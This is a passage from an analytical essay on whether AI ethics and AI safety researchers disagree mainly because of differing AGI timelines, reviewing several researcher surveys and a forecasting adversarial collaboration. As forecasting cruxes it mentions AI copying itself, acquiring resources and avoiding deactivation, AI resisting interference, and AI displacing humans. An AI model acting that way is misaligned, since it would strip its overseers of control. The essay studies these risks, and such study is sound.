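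These averages for safety researchers come from so few people that two or three different answers would have changed them noticeably. The sample included ten safety researchers, but probably only seven rated the statements, since an average of 1.86 is possible with seven whole-number ratings (13 ÷ 7) but not with ten. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

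In Field's survey, people who thought AGI was too far away were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of 0.33) and less likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about them (−0.24). Both links are weak, accounting for about 11% of the variation in the first rating and 6% in the second. The second correlation is almost the same size as the one among AI safety leaders. Field's significance figures imply that roughly 80 people rated both statements, so the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.5.

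The few safety researchers also account for part of the link. From the group averages, we estimate that excluding them would weaken the correlation of 0.33 to about 0.26 and the correlation of −0.24 to about −0.20. With so few people, we could not distinguish a correlation of −0.20 from chance.

The wording is also a problem, because "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines an estimate of distance with a judgement about worry. A researcher who expects AGI in 2080 but wants preparations to start immediately would disagree with it, as would one who expects AGI in 2028. The statement therefore partly measures concern, which should strengthen its correlation with other measures of concern. But single ratings on a five-point scale are imprecise, which tends to weaken correlations.

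At least 19% of respondents agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since 42% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second. These views don't necessarily conflict, because the second statement doesn't mention AGI. One respondent wrote that people wrongly attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI instead of to slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

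### Wanting AGI later is different from expecting it later

Field also reports that "timelines" correlate strongly with views on the seriousness of AI risk, but this variable measures when respondents *want* people to build AGI, not when they expect it. 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous has a reason to want it later, whatever date they expect, so this correlation isn't the evidence the second test needs. The correlation between wanting AGI sooner and thinking it too far away to worry about was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

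Other surveys have asked how fast AI should develop, and their results are also easy to mistake for forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could take that position because they expect AGI soon, or because they think it would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

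### What researchers name as their biggest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger survey by a team at University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analyses answers from 4,260 respondents, or 4.3% of those invited. About three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

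The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 written answers. They sorted these by hand into about fifty categories and could assign an answer to as many as three. These are the four most common worries, along with those most relevant to the split between AI ethics and AI safety:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
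| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The often-repeated finding that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first (3.4%, or about 126 people) depends on a narrow category. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for worries about keeping AI under human control (alignment) and about people losing their agency to it (disempowerment). They put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which is as clear a case as any in the survey of a timeline driving a worry, under unspecified safety fears. Adding alignment and disempowerment to existential risk brings the share to at most 8.4%, and adding two other categories brings it to at most 12%. The true totals are probably lower because one answer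 can fall into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", but still concludes that such fears are a small share of researchers' concerns.

This conclusion is fair, but the survey gives little support to the idea that researchers worry about bias and privacy rather than existential risk. Bias, such as that in the software courts use, was only about one percentage point more common as a concern than existential risk. The most common worries were about how people use AI, and many answers were too vague to show whether the respondent had fraud or an engineered pandemic in mind.

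The survey did not define AGI or ask when researchers expected it, but 51% agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who did not think so. These differences would fit the timeline explanation if researchers who think AGI is inevitable also tend to expect it soon, but someone can think it inevitable and still expect it to take two centuries.

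Two other results fit the explanation less well. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about privacy (5% compared with 2%). If belief in AGI drew attention away from present-day harms, they should have worried about it less. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so many of them apparently welcomed the prospect of AGI.

### Asking for a probability of extinction

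AI Impacts gets much more alarming results by asking a different question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

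| Cause and period | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

About half the researchers in one survey gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, and only 3.4% in the other named existential risk as their main worry, but the same person could give both answers. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of misinformation is nearly certain may worry most about misinformation. Open questions also show what comes to mind first, so many less prominent worries go unmentioned. Questions that ask for a probability make respondents consider an outcome they might never have raised themselves.

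Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and the results are close to UCL's. Of those who answered, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, just behind AI bias making injustice worse.

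Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

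Dietterich's point applies to the question about the long-run effects of such machines, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't make that assumption. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome on the long-run question was also 5%, so the assumption probably made little difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods likewise argues that the finding is robust because all four questions got similar answers.

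His broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem likely, is harder to dismiss, because all four questions ask for a probability in much the same way. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times apart, depending on how they were asked. Their estimates were much lower when they were given examples of other low-probability events. AI researchers have more quantitative training and may be less susceptible, but they gave a higher median probability to extinction caused by losing control of AI than to extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the second includes the first. The figures are good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they are an unreliable measure of how large those researchers think it is.

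Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts did not recruit from the main AI ethics conferences, such as the one on fairness, accountability and transparency. This gap matters more for comparing the two communities, because the survey with the best data on dates largely leaves out the people whose dates are most needed for the first test. AI safety leaders gave a median date nine years earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but they used a less demanding definition of AGI and answered over a year later.

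### Do dates and concern move together?

Grace and colleagues asked about both timelines and risks, so they could have checked directly whether people who expect advanced AI sooner worry more about it. Their paper compares answers by region, seniority, workplace and how much respondents had thought about the subject, but it doesn't cross-tabulate expected dates with concern or with support for safety research. Neither does *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 survey, or Portfolio's report. The anonymised 2023 data are public. About 1,700 respondents gave a date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and Grace and colleagues asked everyone how good or bad such machines would be. The comparison would therefore be easy to make and sensitive enough to detect even a weak link.

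Anyone comparing researchers' levels of concern has to choose the measure carefully, because estimates of the chance of catastrophe by a given date depend partly on when each researcher expects AGI. Suppose Asha and Ben, the two invented forecasters, both think AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrived. Asha gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2060, so her chance of a catastrophe by then is 19%. Ben gives it 62%, so his is 12%. For catastrophe by 2030, however, Ben's figure is 4% and Asha's is 0.4%. Which of them looks more worried depends on the deadline, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI is.

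In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance when the question had no time limit, and 41% still did when it was limited to the next 100 years. Most researchers who saw a substantial risk apparently did not think it was centuries away.

Without a cross-tabulation, the best available evidence comes from comparing groups. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. This fits the idea that researchers who expect AGI sooner worry more about catastrophe. But when asked about long-run effects, the Asian-educated group gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as the North American-educated group, and a higher chance of an extremely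 good one. The groups also differ in many ways besides their timelines, and within each group, the researchers with earlier forecasts may not be the ones who worry more.

The changes between surveys give another indirect test, and the results are mixed:

- Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date moved only one year closer, but the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% to 68%.
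- Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer. Support for safety research barely changed, at 70%, and the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance *fell* from 48% to 38%.
- Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved another five years closer, and the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 5% to 10% on the general question.

The first two comparisons count against the idea that predicted dates drive concern, since concern rose when the dates hardly moved and then levelled off or fell when they moved a lot. The third supports the idea, but more weakly than the doubling of the median suggests. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more of them choose 10% or above. The share choosing 10% or above was 47% on the general question in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 51% across the three versions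 of the question combined in 2024.

Support for safety research is also a poor guide to which side of the split researchers favour. Grace and colleagues defined it as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Half the respondents in 2023 saw work on bias listed as an example, and their answers matched those of the half who didn't. The 70% could include both researchers who want more work on unfair sentencing software and researchers who want more work on preventing an AI takeover.

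The same survey suggests that timelines may instead affect how urgent a risk seems. Respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. We would expect these answers from people who take a danger seriously but think it can wait. It would help to know whether respondents who expected AGI later were more likely to hold this view.

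### Why a correlation would not show what causes what

If the missing comparison showed that researchers who expect AGI sooner are much more worried about catastrophe, their timelines might have caused the worry. But worry might also have shortened their timelines, for instance by leading them to spend more time with others who expect AGI soon.

A third belief could also produce both short timelines and worry about catastrophe. In Field's survey, people who thought AGI was too far away were less likely to think that existing methods can produce it, and more likely to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. A researcher who sees today's AI as an early form of an independent agent could conclude both that AGI is close and that it will be hard to control. If this researcher changed their timeline but still saw AI the same way, they might worry about as much as before. Technical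 background could also help explain the link, since respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to call AGI too far away (a correlation of 0.28).

The same difficulty arises when comparing people by how much they have thought about the subject. In the AI Impacts survey, those who had thought a lot about the extinction question gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about AI risk because they are already concerned. Their data on this point are also shaky, because two tables contradict each other. One shows that 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, which would put the group's median above 10%, but the other gives that median as 5%.

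An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field's survey included a small one. Each respondent read one of four passages chosen at random, including part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance. No passage clearly changed how far away people thought AGI was, so the experiment could not test how changing their timelines affects their concern. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have reliably detected only very large effects.

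A larger experiment could give people real evidence for earlier or later dates, check that their forecasts changed, and then ask which risks they would work on. AI Impacts may already have collected similar data by accident. It randomly asked half its respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task, and the other half for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The answers implied a 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. If expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more, the first group should also have given higher probabilities of catastrophe. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the wording may have changed only the dates people wrote down, not what they believed.

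## Would agreement about dates end the disagreement about catastrophe?

Surveys can show whether researchers who expect AGI sooner worry more, but not how worried they would be if everyone accepted the same date. The third test of the timeline explanation is therefore to ask people to assume the same date, or to judge the risk over a much longer period. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk.

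### The puzzle from the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters forecast dangers to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI, and months of discussion barely narrowed it.

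Disagreement about the next few years could not easily explain the gap, because the two groups often made similar short-term forecasts. For instance, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than both groups expected. The superforecasters' larger error agrees with Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. This gives some reason to trust the experts more on dates, but they could be right about how fast AI will advance and still wrong about how dangerous it is.

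Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up that the institute designed to test these suspicions. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds.

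### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasoning well. The institute also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute began looking for them by asking for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

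Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two sides debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

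The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4. By the end, each group could accurately summarise the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

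Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the failure to persuade meant. One observed that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if an argument hardly moves people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The second reader's point is fair about the argument as a whole, but it doesn't show which steps the sceptics rejected, or whether the date was one of them.

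### How much would a crux settle?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers will be known by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four that the institute worked out in more detail.

Rosenberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how they measure the value of a crux to one person. Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives AI a 35% chance of copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The weighted average of the two is her present 20%, as it must be if her forecasts are consistent. The question is still informative, because either answer would change her estimate. By the institute's measure, it is worth about 2% as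 much to her as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which would put it among the better questions for the concerned group.

A crux that would bring two people closer together is harder to find. The best one in the project asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The institute illustrated its value with a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases). Disagreement here is the sum of what each would gain, on a logarithmic score for accuracy, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For two forecasts p and q, that sum is

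D = (p − q) × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))]

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The institute combined these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. The expected disagreement is then 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or about 1.07, which is 5% less than 1.13. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as closing 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the gaps in percentage points would give a slightly smaller reduction of about one point.

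If METR found these abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes from the other case, in which years pass without the abilities appearing and Yael is partly reassured. If we use Yael's own 31.5% instead of the combined figure, the expected gap in percentage points doesn't change.

The figure of 5% is therefore small partly because of how the measure works. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so no question could be expected to change that estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change estimates more. Their results show that no single forecast for 2030 accounted for these participants' disagreement about 2100.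 Timelines could still matter, since two people can agree about everything up to 2030 and differ by centuries about when later developments will happen.

Some questions would probably push the groups further apart. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from about 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds, probably because they would take it as a sign of convincing new evidence.

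### Supposing that AI advances quickly

Participants also estimated the risk assuming that a particular event had happened. These conditional forecasts come closer to the third test than the value of any crux does, because they let us compare the groups as if they agreed about the event. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Supposition | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
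|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of project) | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| By 2030 an AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 30% | 0.21% | 143 |
| World economic output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 26% | 0.5% | 52 |
| By 2030 METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1.0% | 25 |
| By 2030 AI kills people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second | 17% | 1.3% | 13 |

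The question about economic growth is the best test of timelines in the table. It asked whether AI would bring growth above 15% a year, which is far outside normal experience, by 2070. The concerned group's median estimate was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the highest sceptic estimate was below the lowest in the concerned group. When the sceptics supposed that this growth would happen, their estimate of the risk rose fivefold, so an earlier transformation did make them more worried, but the concerned group's estimate was still 52 times as high.

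This is only an approximate test, because such growth would be evidence about safety as well as speed. Some participants thought it would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, while others took it as a sign of danger. Of the 22 participants, 10 would raise their estimate of the risk, 8 would lower it and 4 would not change it. Asking them to make an assumption about AI capability alone might have brought the groups closer together.

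The sceptics reacted more to evidence of harm than to evidence of speed. Their median estimate rose thirteenfold when they supposed that AI had killed people, but only about twofold when they supposed that AI was improving AI. They also said that real demonstrations persuaded them more than theory, and the security breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is that kind of demonstration. The same 22 people would be worth asking again.

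The conditional figures are fragile. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% when it spent ten minutes on the question about deaths, but 17% when it spent an hour on a more detailed version. That change is large enough to turn the event from one that would worry the group more into one that would reassure it. The comparison between groups is safer than the exact figures, because an error of this size would not remove a 52-fold difference.

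A difference that large can decide what a person works on. In the court audit example, suppose a concerned researcher and a sceptic both expect AGI in 5 years, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ 52-fold. If the project's value is proportional to that chance and the concerned researcher values it at about ten audits, the sceptic values it at about a fifth of an audit. The two would therefore choose different work despite agreeing about the date.

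### Agreement about one date, disagreement about another

Most sceptics and most concerned participants already thought it very likely that AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this "powerful AI" a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Similarly, the institute's 2026 panels of superforecasters and experts gave median dates for AGI only three years apart.

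They may still have expected it later in the century. Someone who gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 could have a median date of 2040 or 2085, and 2085 leaves much less time for a catastrophe before 2100. A fair comparison needs each person's whole distribution of dates, as it did for Asha and Ben.

Participants disagreed more about what would happen after powerful AI. The institute asked them when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

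The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world:

- Some important tasks may need people long after AI can do most of them, as has happened with driving.
- Physical skills may take much longer to develop than cognitive ones, and AI would need them to control resources in the physical world.
- AI may run out of useful training data.
- Cost or collective decisions may keep powerful AI from wide use. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not widely deploy it, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

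Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that one of the four main sources of disagreement about catastrophe is how long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant area. One sceptic, called James in the report, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take a long time to develop AI that advanced, and even longer for it to become misaligned and try to kill everyone.

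The gap between 2045 and 2450 is weaker evidence for the timeline explanation than its size suggests. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced people if they followed the advice of AI systems that really represented their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AI. The dates are about who will be in charge, which depends on how well people keep control as well as on how capable AI becomes. Someone who expects people to keep control of superhuman AI for centuries would give a very late date because they think the risk is low.

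Even if everyone accepted the same date, the other three sources of disagreement would remain: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be difficult even for very advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. On the first, the sceptics agreed that dangerous goals were possible but saw no strong reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones. The concerned group expected advanced AI to pursue resources and resist interference because both help with almost any goal.

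The groups also started from opposite assumptions. Many sceptics thought that several things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while many concerned participants thought that several things would have to go right for it to survive. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, all five will happen about 3% of the time. Whatever the date, someone who thinks extinction requires all five steps would therefore put the risk at about 3%, and someone who thinks survival requires all five would put it at about 97%.

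### A thousand years and a longer list of harms

The study's most quoted result is about the next 1,000 years. The institute asked how likely bad outcomes from AI were over that period, and the median answers were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) introduced the research with the idea that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. The medians look like good evidence that the groups disagree mainly about when disaster will happen.

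But the institute had both extended the period and replaced existential catastrophe with a longer list of outcomes. The list includes extinction, but also the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The institute also asked about the longer list by 2100, so we can look at the two changes separately.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
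|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Any outcome on the longer list by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any outcome on the longer list within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from adding lesser disasters to the question, which cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6 for the period to 2100. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.3. Measured in percentage points, adding lesser disasters widens the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period narrows it to 10. The time horizon therefore matters, but the medians of 30% and 40%, which also cover lesser disasters, do not show that the groups would agree about human extinction over a thousand years. A cleaner test would be to ask both groups about extinction alone over both periods.

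The timing of the sceptics' worries still fits the timeline explanation. The concerned group's median chance of an outcome on the list falls from 35% before 2100 to 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' medians rise from 7.6% to 12% and then 20% over the same periods. (These add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up.) The sceptics thus expected much of the danger to come later, and by Ord's 2014 reasoning, specialised work done today would probably be less useful against later dangers.

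The longer list also shows that some sceptics worried about different harms. They gave AI a 0.02% chance of deliberately causing extinction by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 12%. But they gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by then, twice the concerned group's figure. Misuse and malicious use were also the most common worries in the UCL survey of AI researchers.

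Some sceptics gave low estimates of the risk but still didn't think the problem could wait. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports this view for governments, but a researcher choosing what to work on for a year still has to compare the risk with other problems.

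### Beliefs about causes, and the people who were missing

A December 2025 study examined arguments about AI risk, rather than forecasts, from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. It traced the speakers' disagreement about existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than different moral values. This is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where people disagreed about how AI systems acquire goals and how society reacts to danger. Timelines may still contribute to the disagreement, because they also depend on causal beliefs, such as whether AI can greatly speed up its own development. But people who debate extinction on a podcast are an unusual group, and such a debate gives them little occasion to say which problems matter most.

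The adversarial collaboration has a similar gap, because the institute chose its 22 participants for their strong disagreement and left out people with intermediate views. This probably made the two sides look more distinct than they are in the field. All the forecasts date from 2023, before much of the progress that has since shortened timelines. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version that covers the same kind of debate. There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over many decades, since most research on forecasting skill covers questions resolved within two years.

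The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the institute did not recruit them from AI ethics. Superforecasters are known for estimating probabilities, so their dispute with AI safety researchers was naturally about the probability of extinction. Someone who studies how courts use risk scores might accept the concerned group's dates, and even its 20% estimate, but still object to how the group weighs future deaths against injustice today, or doubt that its research would reduce the risk. The participants forecast catastrophes but did not have to choose between projects, so we cannot tell from their answers how common such objections are.

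## What besides timelines separates the two groups?

The sceptics and AI safety researchers who debated for eight weeks in 2023 disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, but both sides accepted that this was the question to argue about. Many people in AI ethics don't accept that, and they criticise AI safety for whose suffering it counts, what it accepts as evidence and which companies it helps. One way to find out how much of this depends on timelines is to consider what an ethics researcher and a safety researcher would still disagree about if they both expected AGI in 2035.

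*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), written after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, suggests that the main difference between the groups is how likely they think AI is to escape human control. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider the chance negligible "in the foreseeable future". This is an observer's impression, but it fits Field's survey, in which safety researchers and academics disagreed slightly more about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI than about whether AGI is too far away. An ethics researcher might think the chance negligible because such agents are far off, or because people will keep control of them however capable they get. Agreeing on a nearer date, such as 2035, would remove only the first reason.

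### Whose harm comes first?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies racial and social bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them involve enhancing human beings, creating superhuman minds or settling space. In *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public discussion, they explain that they needed an acronym because so many of the people they were writing about belonged to several of these movements.

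Gebru said there that eugenics was her main interest. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute she founded, she and Torres argue that much of the drive towards AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think racism, ableism and similar attitudes are still widespread in the movement and lead it to build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also think nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe, because engineers test a system against the job it is meant to do, and AGI has no specified job.

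Even if the history is entirely right, it doesn't show that fear of extinction is mistaken, since a true belief can have ugly origins. The seven ideologies also don't reliably predict who has that fear. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that Gebru and Torres count both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen as followers of these ideologies. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen, an investor, thinks that delaying AI costs lives. Torres, who rejects all seven ideologies, also supports a moratorium. So the ideologies may explain what people in Silicon Valley take for granted when they argue about AI, but not which side they take.

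Torres's moral objection bears more directly on priorities. On a longtermist view, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of trillions of people who would never be born, rather than the death of 8 billion, and Torres fears that this reasoning could justify neglecting or harming people alive now. Brennan replies that the real dispute is about facts. In Brennan's view, people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan adds that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it very soon, and that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of it.

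Brennan is right that concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism. If our two researchers agreed that AGI in 2035 would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, that would be 400 million expected deaths among people already alive. Giving priority to the worst off wouldn't remove the concern, because a researcher who counted only the poorest tenth of humanity would still find 40 million expected deaths.

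But Brennan goes too far in leaving philosophy out. Some people don't think researchers should choose which risks to work on by adding up expected deaths. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. AlgorithmWatch accepts that future people matter, but rejects calculations in which a small chance of affecting endless future generations outweighs any present wrong. It prefers rights-based views, on which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. If a court uses a biased risk score to lengthen a defendant's sentence, it owes that defendant a remedy regardless of what happens in 2035.

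This disagreement would remain even if both groups expected AGI at the same time, although it might not lead the ethics researcher to ignore catastrophe. A company that exposes 8 billion people to a 5% chance of death without their consent is surely violating their rights as well. If she accepted both the timeline and the risk, she would have a strong reason to try to stop the company, but less reason to help it make AGI safer, as many safety researchers do.

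Brennan also mentions a practical reply to Torres, that longtermist funders such as Open Philanthropy support work for present people as well. But when an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance in 2023, he answered that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. He began by saying that extinction is "not something in the very distant future", so he relied on a timeline as well as a moral ranking. The same answer would have been much less persuasive if he had thought extinction was two centuries away.

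*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the source of the quotation, offers a different moral diagnosis. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. On this account, AI safety's definition of catastrophe determines whose injury counts as a disaster and whose counts as "bias". AI companies' plans for when to hold back a model illustrate this. Most set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, but none for a model that treats racial groups unequally. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia's plan refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

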